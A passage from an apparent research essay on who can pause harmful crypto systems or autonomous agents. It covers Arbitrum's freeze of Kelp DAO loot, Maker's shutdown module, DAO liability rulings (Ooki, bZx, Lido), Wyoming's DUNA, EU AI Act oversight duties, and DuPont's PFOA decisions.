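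In April 2026, the council faced the same thieves that THORChain did. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) describes how the thieves robbed Kelp DAO on 18 April by getting a forged message past the single outside signer that guarded the funds. About a quarter of the stolen money was in an address on Arbitrum.

The council's own record, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how it froze 30,765.67 ether, worth about $71 million. Messages from Ethereum enter Arbitrum through a contract called the inbox. The council replaced this contract with a version that could send a transaction in somebody else's name, used it to move the thief's ether to an address that nobody controls, and then restored the original. This all happened in one step, so nobody else could use the altered contract.

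The council's record dates the freeze to 11:26 pm New York time on 21 April, which must be a day late. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* appeared shortly after midnight on 21 April, and The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the date as 20 April. The council acted two days after the theft, though one commenter on its record praised it for acting "within hours".

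The council apparently spent much of that time deciding whether to act at all. *Arbitrum's $71M ETH freeze following KelpDAO hack reignites crypto decentralization debate*, published by index.vn, reports Steven Goldfeder, co-founder of Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, as saying that the council had first leaned towards leaving the money alone. Griff Green, a council member, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" in a post quoted in index.vn's *Arbitrum acts fast $71M in Ether locked after Kelp security breach*. Law enforcement had told the council whom it suspected of the theft.

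The Arbitrum freeze is the best evidence so far of people using a switch mainly to protect outsiders. Nobody had broken into Arbitrum, and the money didn't belong to its treasury. Some Arbitrum users were at risk because the thief had used stolen tokens as collateral to borrow ether from the lending program Aave, including on Arbitrum. But the freeze wasn't limited to protecting them, and a later proposal to use the money for all the victims, wherever they were, won broad support.

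The council did not have to give up income, though. A thief's few transactions bring Arbitrum hardly any fees, whereas the same thieves earned THORChain about $0.9 million. Arbitrum's decision therefore doesn't show what council members would do if a stop cost the network a month's revenue. Their flat pay might make them more willing to intervene than THORChain's operators, but it comes in ARB, so it would still lose value if a pause lowered the token's price.

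Acting carried some personal risk for council members. In the model, someone who values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of a cent would accept up to $71,000 in trouble and expected legal costs to save strangers $71 million. That is slightly more than a council member's annual pay, and a serious lawsuit could cost much more. This may help explain why the council hesitated.

Members may also have been thinking about re-election. BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026) reports that token holders were voting on six of the twelve seats from 12 April to 3 May, so the freeze happened during the election. Michael Lewellen, a sitting member, won the most votes. Members were answerable to token holders rather than to the people whose money they saved, so a popular rescue could have helped those standing again, and an unpopular one could have lost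 them their seats.

### Fast to freeze, slow to release

The council could freeze the money by itself, but only a vote of the holders could release it. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked for the ether to go towards repaying the victims, and estimated that the process would take 49 days:

- one week of discussion and one week for a non-binding vote
- three days' notice, then two weeks for the binding vote
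- eight days' wait on Arbitrum, at least a week to pass the result to Ethereum, and three days' wait there.

Many people thought this was too slow. Borrowers on Aave were paying interest on loans they couldn't close, and several delegates asked for a shortcut. One council member, writing as an ordinary delegate, strongly opposed using emergency powers again, arguing that slow repayment was not a security emergency and that treating it as one would violate Arbitrum's constitution. The council had accepted a limit on its power even though exceeding it would probably have been popular.

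The non-binding vote passed with 90.96% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). But a week earlier, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had posted a legal notice in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion. They argued that their clients could claim the stolen ether because it was now North Korean property, and warned that moving it could be contempt of court. On 8 May a New York judge allowed the holders to vote on sending the ether to an Aave company, which would have to keep it until the court decided who should get it.

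Aave Labs had offered to cover unlimited legal costs for the council's members, but it made the offer five days after the freeze, so they had acted without it. Aave Labs offered delegates no direct protection, so they had to rely on an insurance scheme. One delegate abstained from the non-binding vote because of the legal risk.

Commenters worried about what else the council could do with the same technique. Nine people had shown that they could move ether out of an address without the owner's signature, and no published rule governed when they could do it again. Several people who supported the freeze wanted a written policy on who could request one and what evidence it required. According to the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread, the governance team of L2BEAT, a research group, thought the later transfer set no worrying precedent because the holders had chosen it and the court had not forced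 them.

The council used the technique again on 29 October 2026, the day of a huge theft from Binance, freezing 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that by 2 December, 160.6 million votes supported returning the funds, just above the required 150 million. The vote was due to close two days later, followed by a wait of at least 18 days before any transfer. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) says that this time Binance's proposal offered council members unlimited legal protection. The same article links to a report that the thieves had moved 80% of another stolen currency, SOL, through THORChain.

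Most of the council's work is less dramatic. Another notice titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a repair to Arbitrum's own governance contracts in May, which took about 66 hours from the first alert. No money was at risk, so the two cases aren't closely comparable, but they give no sign that the council is slower to help outsiders than itself. In October the council blocked new contracts of a type called Stylus because it feared AI-assisted attacks, but existing ones kept working (채, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*).

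### Maker's switch destroyed the tokens of anyone who used it

MakerDAO, now called Sky, issues Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar, and backs it with borrowers' collateral. Holders of a second token, MKR, governed the system. Kozhan and Viswanath-Natraj (2021), in *Fundamentals of the MakerDAO Governance Token*, explain that Maker destroyed MKR as its surplus grew and created more to cover losses. Holders therefore profited from surpluses much as shareholders do from a buyback, and bore losses when new tokens diluted their share.

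Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* describes how some MKR holders could end the whole system. They put MKR into a contract called the Emergency Shutdown Module, which destroyed the tokens immediately. Once the total reached a threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown. There was no vote, and the remaining holders couldn't overrule it. At THORChain, by contrast, four operators can undo a three-vote halt. Delegates couldn't use other people's tokens for this, according to *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*.

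The module was for emergencies such as a serious bug or a hostile majority. If someone bought enough MKR to control the votes and tried to steal the collateral, the minority could shut the system down before the theft took effect. A majority could also disable the module, according to MakerDAO's *ESM*, so the minority's protection depended on the delay between a vote and its execution. That is probably why MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM threshold and Increase the Governance Delay* (2021) combined both changes in one poll of holders.

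The threshold rose. An early copy of Maker's manual, *Emergency Shutdown*, lists it as 50,000 MKR. By May 2022 it was 100,000, and MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) proposed raising it to 150,000, or about 15% of all MKR.

A higher threshold makes sabotage more expensive. At an assumed price of $1,000 per token, destroying the 150,000 MKR now required costs $150 million. Someone who could make $120 million by betting against Dai would profit from a shutdown at the old threshold of 100,000 but not at the new one. They also could not borrow the tokens and return them afterward, because triggering the shutdown destroys them. But the higher threshold also makes an honest shutdown harder.

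### Who would press a button that costs them everything?

A selfish holder with no other interest in Maker never gains financially from using this switch. If the shutdown succeeds, the holder has already given up the tokens that the shutdown might have saved. Waiting is at least as good, even if the tokens will probably become worthless, because they might keep some value. A new version of Maker could reimburse the people who sacrificed their tokens, but they would have to trust that it would.

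Concern for others may not be enough either. Suppose there are a million MKR at $1,000 each, and a bug threatens $5 billion of other people's money. If each holder values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of a cent, preventing the loss is worth $5 million to each holder.

- Someone with 1% of the tokens would have to give up $10 million, so they refuse even if they are certain that the shutdown will succeed.
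- Someone with 0.1% would give up $1 million and would gladly do it if success were certain. But the shutdown needs 150 holders of that size. If this holder thinks there is only a 10% chance that enough others will join, the sacrifice is worth $500,000 to them and costs twice as much.

The contract destroyed early contributors' tokens even if the total never reached the threshold, so everyone had a reason to wait for others to contribute first.

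The people most likely to use such a costly switch are those with something larger to protect, such as a borrower with a lot of collateral in Maker, and those who already consider their MKR worthless. It would also attract idealists and saboteurs. The cost deters careless use, but it also deters most ordinary owners who would like to stop a harm and can't afford to lose their whole investment. Anyone who pays it is clearly serious, but they may want either to rescue the system or to profit from wrecking it.

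The shutdown evidently never happened, since it would have ended the system that Sky still runs, though some holders may have destroyed tokens without reaching the threshold. In July 2022, *Forum at a Glance* (nothsa, alec and artem_gordon, 2022) summarised calculations by a community member who found the threshold safe but suggested that Maker might want to disable the module anyway. Sky's documentation now labels the module "deprecated".

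Maker also developed a less drastic option. ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO DSS Emergency Spells* describes ready-made emergency measures that skip the usual delay after a vote. Because these measures still go through governance, they don't give a losing minority the protection that the shutdown module did.

### What the deciders risk

| | Hyperliquid's validators | Arbitrum's Security Council | Maker's shutdown module |
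|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Validators, now by a vote weighted by stake | Nine of twelve elected members | Holders willing to destroy enough MKR (150,000 under the 2022 proposal) |
| What they are paid from | Staked HYPE, whose value depends on the exchange | $5,000 a month in ARB | MKR, which gains value as Maker's surplus grows |
| What acting costs them | Little directly; criticism and perhaps a lower HYPE price | Time, legal risk and perhaps their seats | Every token they put in |
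| Who can dismiss them | People who stake HYPE, including the foundation | ARB holders, at elections | Nobody, though a majority could disable the module |

HYPE fell by 20% during the JELLY affair, so the validators' decision may have been costly. But the fall began as news of the fight spread, and some of it probably reflected fear for the vault rather than disapproval of the rescue.

Arbitrum's arrangement suits a profitable agent best, because the people who can pause it don't depend on its earnings. But token holders elect those people, so holders who wanted an agent to keep making money by harming strangers could elect members who wouldn't pause it. Holders also approved a proposal by Frisson, in *[CONSTITUTIONAL] AIP* to lengthen council terms from one year to two, which may make elections less frequent. Longer terms would give members more freedom to make an unpopular decision to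 pause an agent, but would give holders less chance to remove members who abuse their power.

### When the few are fooled, pressured or bought

A small group is also easier to attack. In early April 2026, thieves took $285 million from the trading platform Drift after spending weeks deceiving the people who held its keys, according to Runtime Verification. Arbitrum's nine-signature rule should make this harder. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of fooling each of the twelve council members, the chance of fooling at least nine would be about 1 in 6 million.

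In practice the members aren't independent. They read the same alerts, and for the Kelp DAO freeze they all checked a transaction prepared by the same contributors. They also relied on law enforcement to identify the thief. A mistaken identification could have led all of them to freeze an innocent person's money, although the holders could later have voted to return it.

Pressure can come from courts, governments or criminals. Council members' names are public, so voters can hold them responsible, but others can also threaten or sue them. THORChain's operators are anonymous, which makes them harder to hold responsible and harder to threaten or sue.

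Requiring many signatures makes a stop easier to block. Nine of the council's twelve members must agree, so any four can block an emergency action by refusing or being unreachable. If each member has a 10% chance of being unreachable, the council has about a 2.6% chance of being unable to act, even if everyone else agrees. An investor who wanted to keep a harmful agent running would need to win over four members.

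Lowering the requirement to three signatures would nearly eliminate that problem, but the chance of an attacker fooling enough members would rise to 11%. That risk might be acceptable for a short pause that expires automatically, where a mistake costs a few hours' income, but taking it would be reckless with a power like the one Arbitrum's council used, which can move money out of anybody's account.

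## Ooki DAO and Lido: legal liability for owners who take part

One Arbitrum delegate abstained from the vote on the Kelp DAO ether because of the legal risk. That worry has some basis, since in three American cases since 2022 a regulator or judge has treated people as members of a DAO, and so as possibly responsible for what it did. In two of them, taking part in governance counted against an owner and staying passive helped.

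### Ooki DAO: membership by voting

The company bZeroX ran software on Ethereum that let anyone place leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. Its administrator keys allowed it to update the code, pause trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California quotes Kistner explaining the plan on a public call. He said the founders would be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply, "because we've given it all to the community".

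The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the CFTC described the DAO as an unincorporated association of "Ooki Token Holders who have voted those tokens to govern the Ooki Protocol". The CFTC served the lawsuit through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website.

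This definition makes some sense, because the voters ran the business. But it also covers a holder who voted once, in favour of obeying the law, and excludes one who never voted and only hoped the price would rise.

Summer Mersinger, one of the CFTC's five commissioners, dissented from the Ooki DAO action. She agreed that the founders had broken the law but found nothing in the statute that made token holders liable for voting. She thought that defining the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted was arbitrary and would discourage good governance, and that the agency could have pursued the founders for aiding and abetting instead.

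The CFTC won *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* by default in June 2023 because nobody appeared in court for the DAO. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California imposed a penalty of $643,542, the statutory $214,514 for each of three violations. He reasoned that token holders controlled the software because they could vote to update its code, pause trading and direct funds to users. Industry groups had objected that these votes had nothing to do with opening customers' trades, but Orrick answered that the holders controlled the software through its keys.

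So the power to pause was part of the evidence that the owners were in charge. If an agent's owners insist on being able to pause it, they may give a future plaintiff similar evidence against them.

The judgment is a weak precedent, though. Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's factual claims were true, and he penalized the DAO rather than any named voter. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* calls it unclear whether the court meant to settle who counts as a member for liability purposes.

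The judgment also stopped the business without the owners' help. Orrick ordered the website shut down because this might be the only way to make the ban effective, and according to the CFTC (2023), the order also applied to the companies that provided the site's hosting and domain name. The software was on a blockchain, but most customers presumably reached it through the website.

### bZx: membership by holding

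Customers sued the same DAO under its earlier name, bZx. In November 2021 a developer opened an infected Word document, and a hacker used the developer's keys to steal about $55 million. Nineteen customers who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. Holders had approved a compensation plan, but the customers alleged that it would take thousands of years to repay everyone.

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't intend to form one. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. In March 2023 the judge in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* found it plausible that bZx was a partnership of everyone who held its token, whether or not they voted, so Kistner and two investment firms had to keep defending the case. The judge dismissed the claims against the founders' two companies because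 the customers hadn't alleged that either company held tokens.

The judge considered income as well as control, and treated holders' ability to vote themselves dividend-like payments from the treasury as evidence of a partnership. California law also presumes that anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner in it. Tokens that pay out an agent's revenue would therefore strengthen a plaintiff's case, particularly if they also give holders voting rights.

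### Lido: membership by taking part

Lido, the staking service with the temporary pause committee, keeps 5% of the rewards it earns for customers, or about $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its LDO tokens in spring 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. He also sued four investment firms as partners in the business.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the claims against three of the firms to proceed:

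- *Paradigm* had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of the total. Lido's website said that Paradigm contributed research and code and could lend its expertise to governance.
- *Andreessen Horowitz* had bought $70 million worth. It announced that it would be a "governance participant" and on at least one occasion gave an opinion on what Lido should focus on.
- *Dragonfly* had bought $25 million worth, then voted to sell itself more and said it looked forward to being more active. Chhabria called this one a closer call.

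Chhabria dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens and that Lido called it a strategic partner. Samuels could add the firm back to the suit if evidence emerged that it had helped govern Lido.

Some of this evidence of participation is slight. Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly had mostly announced their intentions, and an equally large investor that kept quiet would have been harder to sue. But Robot isn't quite an example of an owner who only collects payments, because Lido had never paid its holders anything. If it had, the presumption about sharing profits might have counted against Robot too.

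Lido's defenders also argued that it was only software, running without human management. Chhabria rejected this because, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Anyone could copy the code, but this didn't matter because Samuels was suing the people who operated one particular copy. The owners of an autonomous agent could expect a similar answer, although they would have a better argument if the agent had no staff and held no votes.

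The three cases would treat the same holder differently:

| Holder | CFTC's definition in Ooki | Sarcuni | Samuels's theory in Lido |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never votes | Not a member | Partner | Not a partner |
| Owns a little and votes once | Member | Partner | Probably not a partner |
| Owns a lot and helps govern | Member, if it has voted | Partner | Partner |
| Receives payouts but has no vote | Not a member | Unclear | Probably not a partner |

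Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) notes that not everyone accepts the broad view in Sarcuni. None of the three rulings followed a trial, and in each the judge assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true. Chhabria expressly left open whether the partnership includes only Lido's founders or everyone with a token. The latest report on Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* page is from January 2025, when a law firm was asking to help lead the case.

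### What liability does to a holder's decision

Limited liability caps the share of a loss that an owner bears, and partnership liability removes that cap. Suppose someone owns 1% of an agent worth $2 million, and the agent is about to cause $10 million of harm to outsiders.

- With limited liability, this holder can lose at most $20,000.
- As a partner who pays only a proportional share, the holder would lose $100,000.
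- If the other partners are anonymous and the victims can't find them, the holder could owe the whole $10 million. The law would allow the holder to recover the others' shares from them, but somebody would first have to find them.

A selfish holder who is already a partner therefore has a much stronger reason to pause the agent. But liability can deter a holder who has stayed out of governance from getting involved. In the model's first example, a vote for the pause was worth $4.95 to a holder with 0.01%. If voting adds even a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay $100,000, its expected cost is $10, so that holder will abstain.

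The rule in Sarcuni avoids this problem, because a holder who is liable anyway loses nothing by voting, but it may deter cautious investors from buying the token at all. The narrower rule in Lido protects small investors but gives large ones a reason to look passive. That might occasionally help outsiders, since a large holder who is afraid to vote won't vote against a pause either.

### Limited partners who gave orders

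Courts faced a similar problem with limited partnerships long before blockchains. A limited partnership has at least one general partner, who runs the business and is liable for its debts, and limited partners, who invest and can normally lose only their investment. Under the Uniform Limited Partnership Act of 1916, a model law that most American states adopted, a limited partner who took part in controlling the business became liable as a general partner.

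In *Holzman v. de Escamilla*, a 1948 California case, two limited partners in a vegetable farm helped choose the crops, sometimes against the general partner's wishes. They could also sign cheques without the general partner, who couldn't sign any without one of them. Eventually they made the general partner resign as manager. When the farm went bankrupt, the court held both limited partners liable for its debts.

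Later versions of the model law weakened this rule and then abolished it. The 1985 version made a controlling limited partner liable only to people who reasonably believed, from the partner's behavior, that they were dealing with a general partner. It also listed things a limited partner could safely do, including voting to remove a general partner or dissolve the business. Under the 2001 version, limited partners no longer became liable just for taking part in management.

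The 1985 list is a useful precedent for co-owned agents because it protected a vote to shut the business down without protecting everything else an investor might do. Under a similar rule, voting to pause an agent, or asking someone else to pause it, would never be evidence of partnership. But DAO members can't get the existing protections just by behaving like limited partners, because a limited partnership exists only if somebody registers it.

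### Why developers give control away

Securities law gives developers a reason to give up control. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a scheme is an investment contract, and so a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A company that sells tokens and then runs the agent, fixes it and decides when to pause it fits this definition well. The SEC's report on The DAO showed that letting token holders vote doesn't necessarily keep a token from being a security. Duane Morris' *The DAO of Liability* (2024) describes the Lido ruling as consistent with the SEC's position that being a DAO does not exempt an organization from registration.

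An agent's tokens look more like securities if a company keeps control, while the token holders look more like partners if they take control themselves. A designer might avoid both problems by building an agent that nobody controls, but then nobody could stop it.

The CLARITY Act, a crypto market bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would have added to this pull. It offered easier treatment to tokens of a "mature" blockchain system, meaning one not controlled by any person or group under common control. Among other tests, nobody could have the power to change the system alone or to direct 20% or more of the votes. Senate committees then worked on their own versions. Under a test like the House's, a developer might hesitate to keep an emergency key, even one meant only for safety, unless the final rules made an exception for it.

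The effect may be smaller for agents than for blockchains. The House bill was mainly about tokens whose value comes from the use of a blockchain, and a token that pays out an agent's earnings might not qualify even if nobody controls the agent.

### A legal form that protects voters

The simplest way for a DAO's members to avoid being partners is to form the DAO under a law other than partnership law. Under the California statute quoted in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, an association formed that way is not a partnership. The judge noted that bZx's partners had chosen not to register it as an entity with limited liability.

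Wyoming created a legal form to limit this liability, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), under a law that took effect in July 2024. A DUNA needs at least 100 members. It can own property, make contracts and appear in court, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it or vote. They remain liable for their own wrongdoing.

Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, wrote "It's time to DUNA" in response to the Lido ruling, in a post that Bankless reproduced. His employer is affiliated with one of the defendants, but the advice is still sensible.

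A DUNA suits revenue-sharing agents badly, though, because it can't pay dividends and has to use any profit for a nonprofit purpose. It can pay members reasonable compensation for services, which may include voting. Botto's weekly payments to people who vote on its art might qualify, depending on their size. Payments under a contract like ERC-7641, which go to everyone who holds the token, look much more like dividends. Buybacks may offer a way around the ban on dividends. Uniswap, a large blockchain exchange, adopted a DUNA in 2025 and later voted to use fees to destroy its own tokens.

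A DUNA also restores the cap on members' losses. Members can then vote for a pause without risking their savings, but the cap gives selfish members less reason to want a pause when the victims are outsiders.

### A duty to stop

The law can also require somebody to intervene. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "deployer" of an AI system, meaning a person or body that uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or judging who can get a loan, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or people's rights must tell the authorities and suspend its use. The Act also requires the provider to design the system so that people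 can interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. The duties would not cover many tokenised agents, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include making art or trading cryptocurrency.

Suppose, however, that an agent decides who gets loans in Europe. A thousand people hold its tokens and vote on its lending rules, and a small company runs its servers. Is the deployer the company, the token holders, or both?

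The company that supplied the language model probably isn't the deployer, because it doesn't decide how the agent uses the model. The company running the servers is the most likely candidate if it can change the agent's instructions and switch it off. If it only rents out machines, the agent runs under somebody else's authority. The DAO could then be the deployer, since it sets the lending rules and the Act's definition covers any "other body" as well as companies. A regulator might instead treat the few large holders who decide the votes as the deployers. Somebody who only receives payouts isn't using the system in any ordinary sense.

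If the DAO is the deployer, a voting procedure like Botto's would be a poor way to meet its duties, because a DAO that needs 12 days to decide can't suspend anything promptly. It would have to appoint people with the power to act at once. The Lido case created the opposite incentive, since an investor was safer the less it did. But both rules apply to whoever is in control, so holders could try to escape either one by giving up control. A duty to intervene works better if the law requires someone to accept it before the agent starts operating.

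### Has liability kept people from voting?

Jennings also argued, in a statement quoted in The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*, that after the Lido ruling "any DAO participation (even posting in a forum)" could make members liable. This goes further than the ruling, which concerned large investors with a meaningful role in governance. But Chhabria left open the possibility of broader liability, and a cautious lawyer might well advise a client not to post in a DAO's forum.

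Lido's own votes allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2022, before the Ooki lawsuit, holders rejected a sale of tokens to Dragonfly. The Block's *Lido DAO votes no to selling $14.5 million in LDO tokens* reports that 43 million LDO, or 66% of the votes, opposed the sale, which implies that about 65 million were cast. In July 2024, after the Ooki and Sarcuni rulings, holders voted on whether to pay a company called Dolphin to seek dismissal of Samuels's case against Lido. The forum thread *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO* records 51.2 million LDO in favour.

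That is about a fifth fewer votes, but the comparison is weak evidence. The first vote was on a contested sale to an investor. The second was nearly unanimous, as far as the thread shows, and organisers opened it outside the normal timetable, within hours of announcing it, because a court deadline was approaching. Both votes also came before the Lido ruling.

In the 2024 vote, supporters backed spending up to $200,000 from a common treasury to argue that they were not an organisation. The proposal acknowledged that this collective decision might help Samuels show that Lido could be sued, but also noted that staying out of court hadn't saved Ooki DAO. Individuals have a similar problem, since a lawyer told Blockworks, in *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, that defending a DAO in court could mark a person as one of its members.

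ParaSwap's vote on the Bybit refund is some evidence that legal risk does not deter owners in general from voting. It drew a record turnout in March 2025, four months after the Lido ruling, even though members were openly discussing lawsuits. However, most of those voters were anonymous, and people who can't be identified have little to fear from a partnership claim.

The effect is more likely among wealthy holders whose names are known. The investment firms in the Lido case denied being part of the DAO, according to the proposal to hire Dolphin. In many DAOs, one large delegate decides whether a vote reaches the minimum turnout, so a motion to pause an agent could fail because a single firm abstained on its lawyers' advice. Average turnout would barely change. A better test would track the same identifiable investors from before November 2024 to after it, and check whether they voted less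 often than anonymous holders with similar stakes.

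## DuPont, Boeing and OpenAI: company boards and the people paid from profits

Company law settles in advance who is liable, a question that judges had to answer for Ooki and Lido. Shareholders have limited liability, and a board of directors has the legal power to stop any of the company's activities. But directors and executives usually receive part of their pay in shares or bonuses, so the people who could stop a harmful business often earn more if it continues. Lawsuits against DuPont and Boeing uncovered internal records that show what some of these people knew and when. OpenAI instead gave control to a board on which most directors had no share in the profits.

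### DuPont's three options

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of DuPont's internal documents to reconstruct how the company dealt with the danger it posed.

By the end of the 1970s DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported deformities in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and other places nearby, and found PFOA in the samples.

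The heads of DuPont's nine business units met that May to discuss whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and install equipment to reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives chose to carry on. DuPont later more than doubled production.

### The price of an incinerator

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each choice would have cost, in 1984 dollars:

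| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Installing and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to neighbours' health without one | At least $369 million |
| Profits lost by giving up PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Legal penalties that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, according to DuPont's memo of the meeting. The health estimate covers six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. It includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year and values a lost life at $3.6 million. It leaves out environmental damage and everyone who lived further away, so the true figure is probably higher.

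For society, the incinerator was an easy decision, since it would have prevented about $20 of harm for every dollar spent. For shareholders, it depended on the chance that DuPont would be caught. The incinerator was worth it financially only if

π × $100 million > $18.8 million

where π is the probability of detection and punishment. The choice flips at about 19%. Below that, polluting was the more profitable option. In the terms of the model in the second section, shareholders needed to bear a little over 5% of the harm before it paid them to prevent it.

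The threshold is high because DuPont paid so late. Its largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984 at the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales used. The smaller settlements of 2005 were worth more than twice that. If DuPont had paid all the penalties ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and a 7.4% chance of being caught would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

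The calculation also leaves out the cost of a damaged reputation. If that damage had added $100 million to the total, the threshold would have been about 9%. The incinerator's cost appears to be calculated as if it would run forever. Counting only the years to 2013 lowers that cost to about $15 million and the threshold to 15%.

Giving up PFOA altogether, by contrast, would have cost shareholders about eleven times the eventual penalties, so it would have lost them money even if they had been certain of being caught. By this deliberately low estimate of the harm, it wasn't clearly better for society either. The sensible intervention was to limit the pollution rather than shut down.

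### Did DuPont expect to get away with it?

Nobody knows how likely DuPont's executives thought they were to be caught. Insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they took the danger of a lawsuit seriously. Shapira and Zingales still think the executives would have put the chance below 19%, because the case against DuPont depended on a series of unlikely events.

A farming family whose cattle had died found the lawyer Robert Bilott through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails without realising that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced a study large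 enough to link PFOA to disease. If four events are independent and each has a 50% chance of happening, all four will happen only about 6% of the time.

This argument probably understates the risk, because it covers only one of the ways DuPont could have been caught. An employee at 3M, for example, had reported concerns about the chemical to regulators. Better evidence on the odds of being caught comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had withheld. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. So a company that hid a danger in 1984 was one of many, and had little reason to expect the regulator to find out.

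### Payouts or concealment?

DuPont's shareholders didn't know about the choice between pollution and an incinerator, so they can't have made it. The directors may not have known either. Shapira and Zingales found no sign in the documents that the board or the chief executive took an active part in the decision, and after questioning a later chief executive, Bilott had the impression that the worst facts hadn't reached the top of the company.

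The executives at the meeting knew much more, though perhaps not everything. The memo left out important findings and recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales find repeated decisions to keep using a profitable chemical and to avoid learning more about it, but no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt people.

The executives' pay could help explain why they didn't stop using PFOA, but it is a poor explanation of why they didn't buy the incinerator. They collectively held options on about 1.5 million shares, and most directors belonged to a bonus plan tied to earnings. But DuPont had roughly 240 million shares, so the incinerator would have cost about eight cents a share. That would have reduced the total value of the executives' options by about $120,000, while giving up PFOA would have reduced it by nearly $7 million. They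 may have worried that installing an incinerator would amount to admitting the danger, or they may have treated it as an avoidable expense.

Income also gave people a reason to keep the secret. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When a memo on those effects circulated in 1994, the recipients had to return their numbered copies for shredding. One insider later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." Shareholders did nothing because they didn't know about the effects, but the profits were part of the reason they didn't know.

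DuPont's conduct after 2000 is stronger evidence of unwillingness to intervene than the 1984 meeting. By 2000, the company knew that PFOA caused cancer in animals and that levels near the plant exceeded its own safety guideline. When 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical, DuPont began making it itself.

The people who made the original decision had little to fear from all this. Of the 29 directors in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the press began to pay attention. Shapira and Zingales searched for coverage linking the rest to PFOA and found none.

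### Would a shareholder vote have helped?

Hart and Zingales's theory suggests that owners with small stakes would have voted for the cleaner option. Shapira and Zingales doubt that a vote would have worked at DuPont, because executives would probably have kept the damaging information from shareholders and one large shareholder had too much money at stake.

The point about the large shareholder is convincing for a vote on giving up PFOA but not for a vote on the incinerator. Someone who owned a fifth of DuPont would have lost about $220 million if the company had given up PFOA, and would have had to value a dollar of harm to the neighbours at about 60 cents of their own money to vote for it. Their share of the incinerator's cost would have been less than $4 million, so valuing a dollar of harm at about one cent would have been enough. The main obstacle to a vote for the incinerator was secrecy.

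### Boeing between the crashes

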